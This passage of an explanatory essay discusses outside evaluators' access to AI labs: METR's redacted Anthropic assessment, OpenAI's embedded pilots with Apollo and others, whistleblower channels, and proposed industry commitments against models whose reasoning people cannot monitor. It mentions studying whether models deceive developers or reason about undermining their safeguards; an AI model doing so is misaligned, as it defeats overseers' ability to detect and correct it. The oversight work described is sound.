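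The first public result came in November, when METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other developers' work, but a company protecting its profits could give the same reason.

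Readers have to take METR's word for the hidden evidence, but they know what kind of evidence it is because METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR also said whether its findings depended on the missing parts. The right to report redactions is valuable because when evaluators have it and mention none, readers can reasonably assume that there were none of importance. Readers could not make that assumption about OpenAI's summer pilot.

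### OpenAI's second attempt

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreement with Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, is the most relevant to the Astra dispute. One of the four questions in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether people could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its safeguards. A clear answer would give the public most of what it needed to know about Astra's design while revealing very little to rivals about how to build it.

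The other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz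 points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He still welcomes them as a first step, because OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily.

Companies have a real reason to limit access. Suppose 300 employees know a design and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 45%. Adding six equally careful evaluators raises it by less than one percentage point. If each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the chance would rise to 51%. Evaluators add little risk when many employees already know a secret, but they would add a lot if only ten people knew it.

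The calculation doesn't account for who might receive a leak. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a careless remark by one of its staff could pass one company's information to its closest rival. Using a separate team for each company would reduce this risk. OpenAI's rules also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and observe a cooling-off period.

### Protected channels for staff

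Employees often know what a company has left out of the material it shows evaluators. A protected channel lets an employee describe a dangerous design to someone who can act on the information and keep it confidential, without technical details having to reach the press.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people with authority inside the company. It does not cover reports to a nonprofit such as METR, so it would have given Korbak little protection for his conversations with METR's investigators. Officials may also be unable to do much with a report about an opaque design, because no law forbids such designs and a state lawyer may not understand why the opacity matters.

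Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can interact with auditors. Such rules could cover which people an employee may talk to, what they may not discuss and which messaging service to use. A complete record of the messages would let an employee prove that they had shared no secrets, or let the company prove that they had. But the company shouldn't be able to read the record whenever it likes, or nobody will use the channel to criticise a manager. An independent party could hold the record and open it only after a formal accusation.

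OpenAI's November rules solve part of this problem but create another. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This keeps Apollo from publishing rumours as findings, and a refusal will embarrass OpenAI a little. But unless Apollo can establish an employee's warning independently, it has to take the warning to OpenAI before publishing it, and in a small team OpenAI may guess who gave it.

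### Promises about what people can read

Companies could also promise one another not to build models that people can't monitor. Balesni was working on such commitments with people at other companies before his dismissal, according to Scripps News. A promise that names a design, such as one not to use recurrent depth, is easy to understand, but it draws attention to the design and doesn't cover any other way of making a model opaque. A promise about results avoids both problems, for example an agreement that people reading a model's notes must catch a fixed share of the misbehaviour in an agreed set of tests.

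Outsiders can't check Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. A limit that compares each model with the previous one would be too loose. If every generation may double the depth of the last, three generations permit an eightfold increase. The limit has to use a fixed baseline, and someone independent has to measure each model's depth.

Measurement matters because a company that keeps the promise loses money if its rivals secretly break it. If five companies each have an 80% chance of keeping an unchecked promise, the chance that all five keep it is about 33%. If evaluators raise each company's chance to 95%, the chance that all five keep it rises to about 77%. The evaluators would need access to unreleased models and their chains of thought, but not necessarily to the designs, so even METR's restricted access at Anthropic might be enough.

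Competition law is another obstacle. A pact to avoid a cheaper design closely resembles an agreement between competitors to sell a worse product. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Under the accord, signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, which may give them some legal protection, though no court has said so. They could use those meetings to agree on a test of whether people can still monitor their models.
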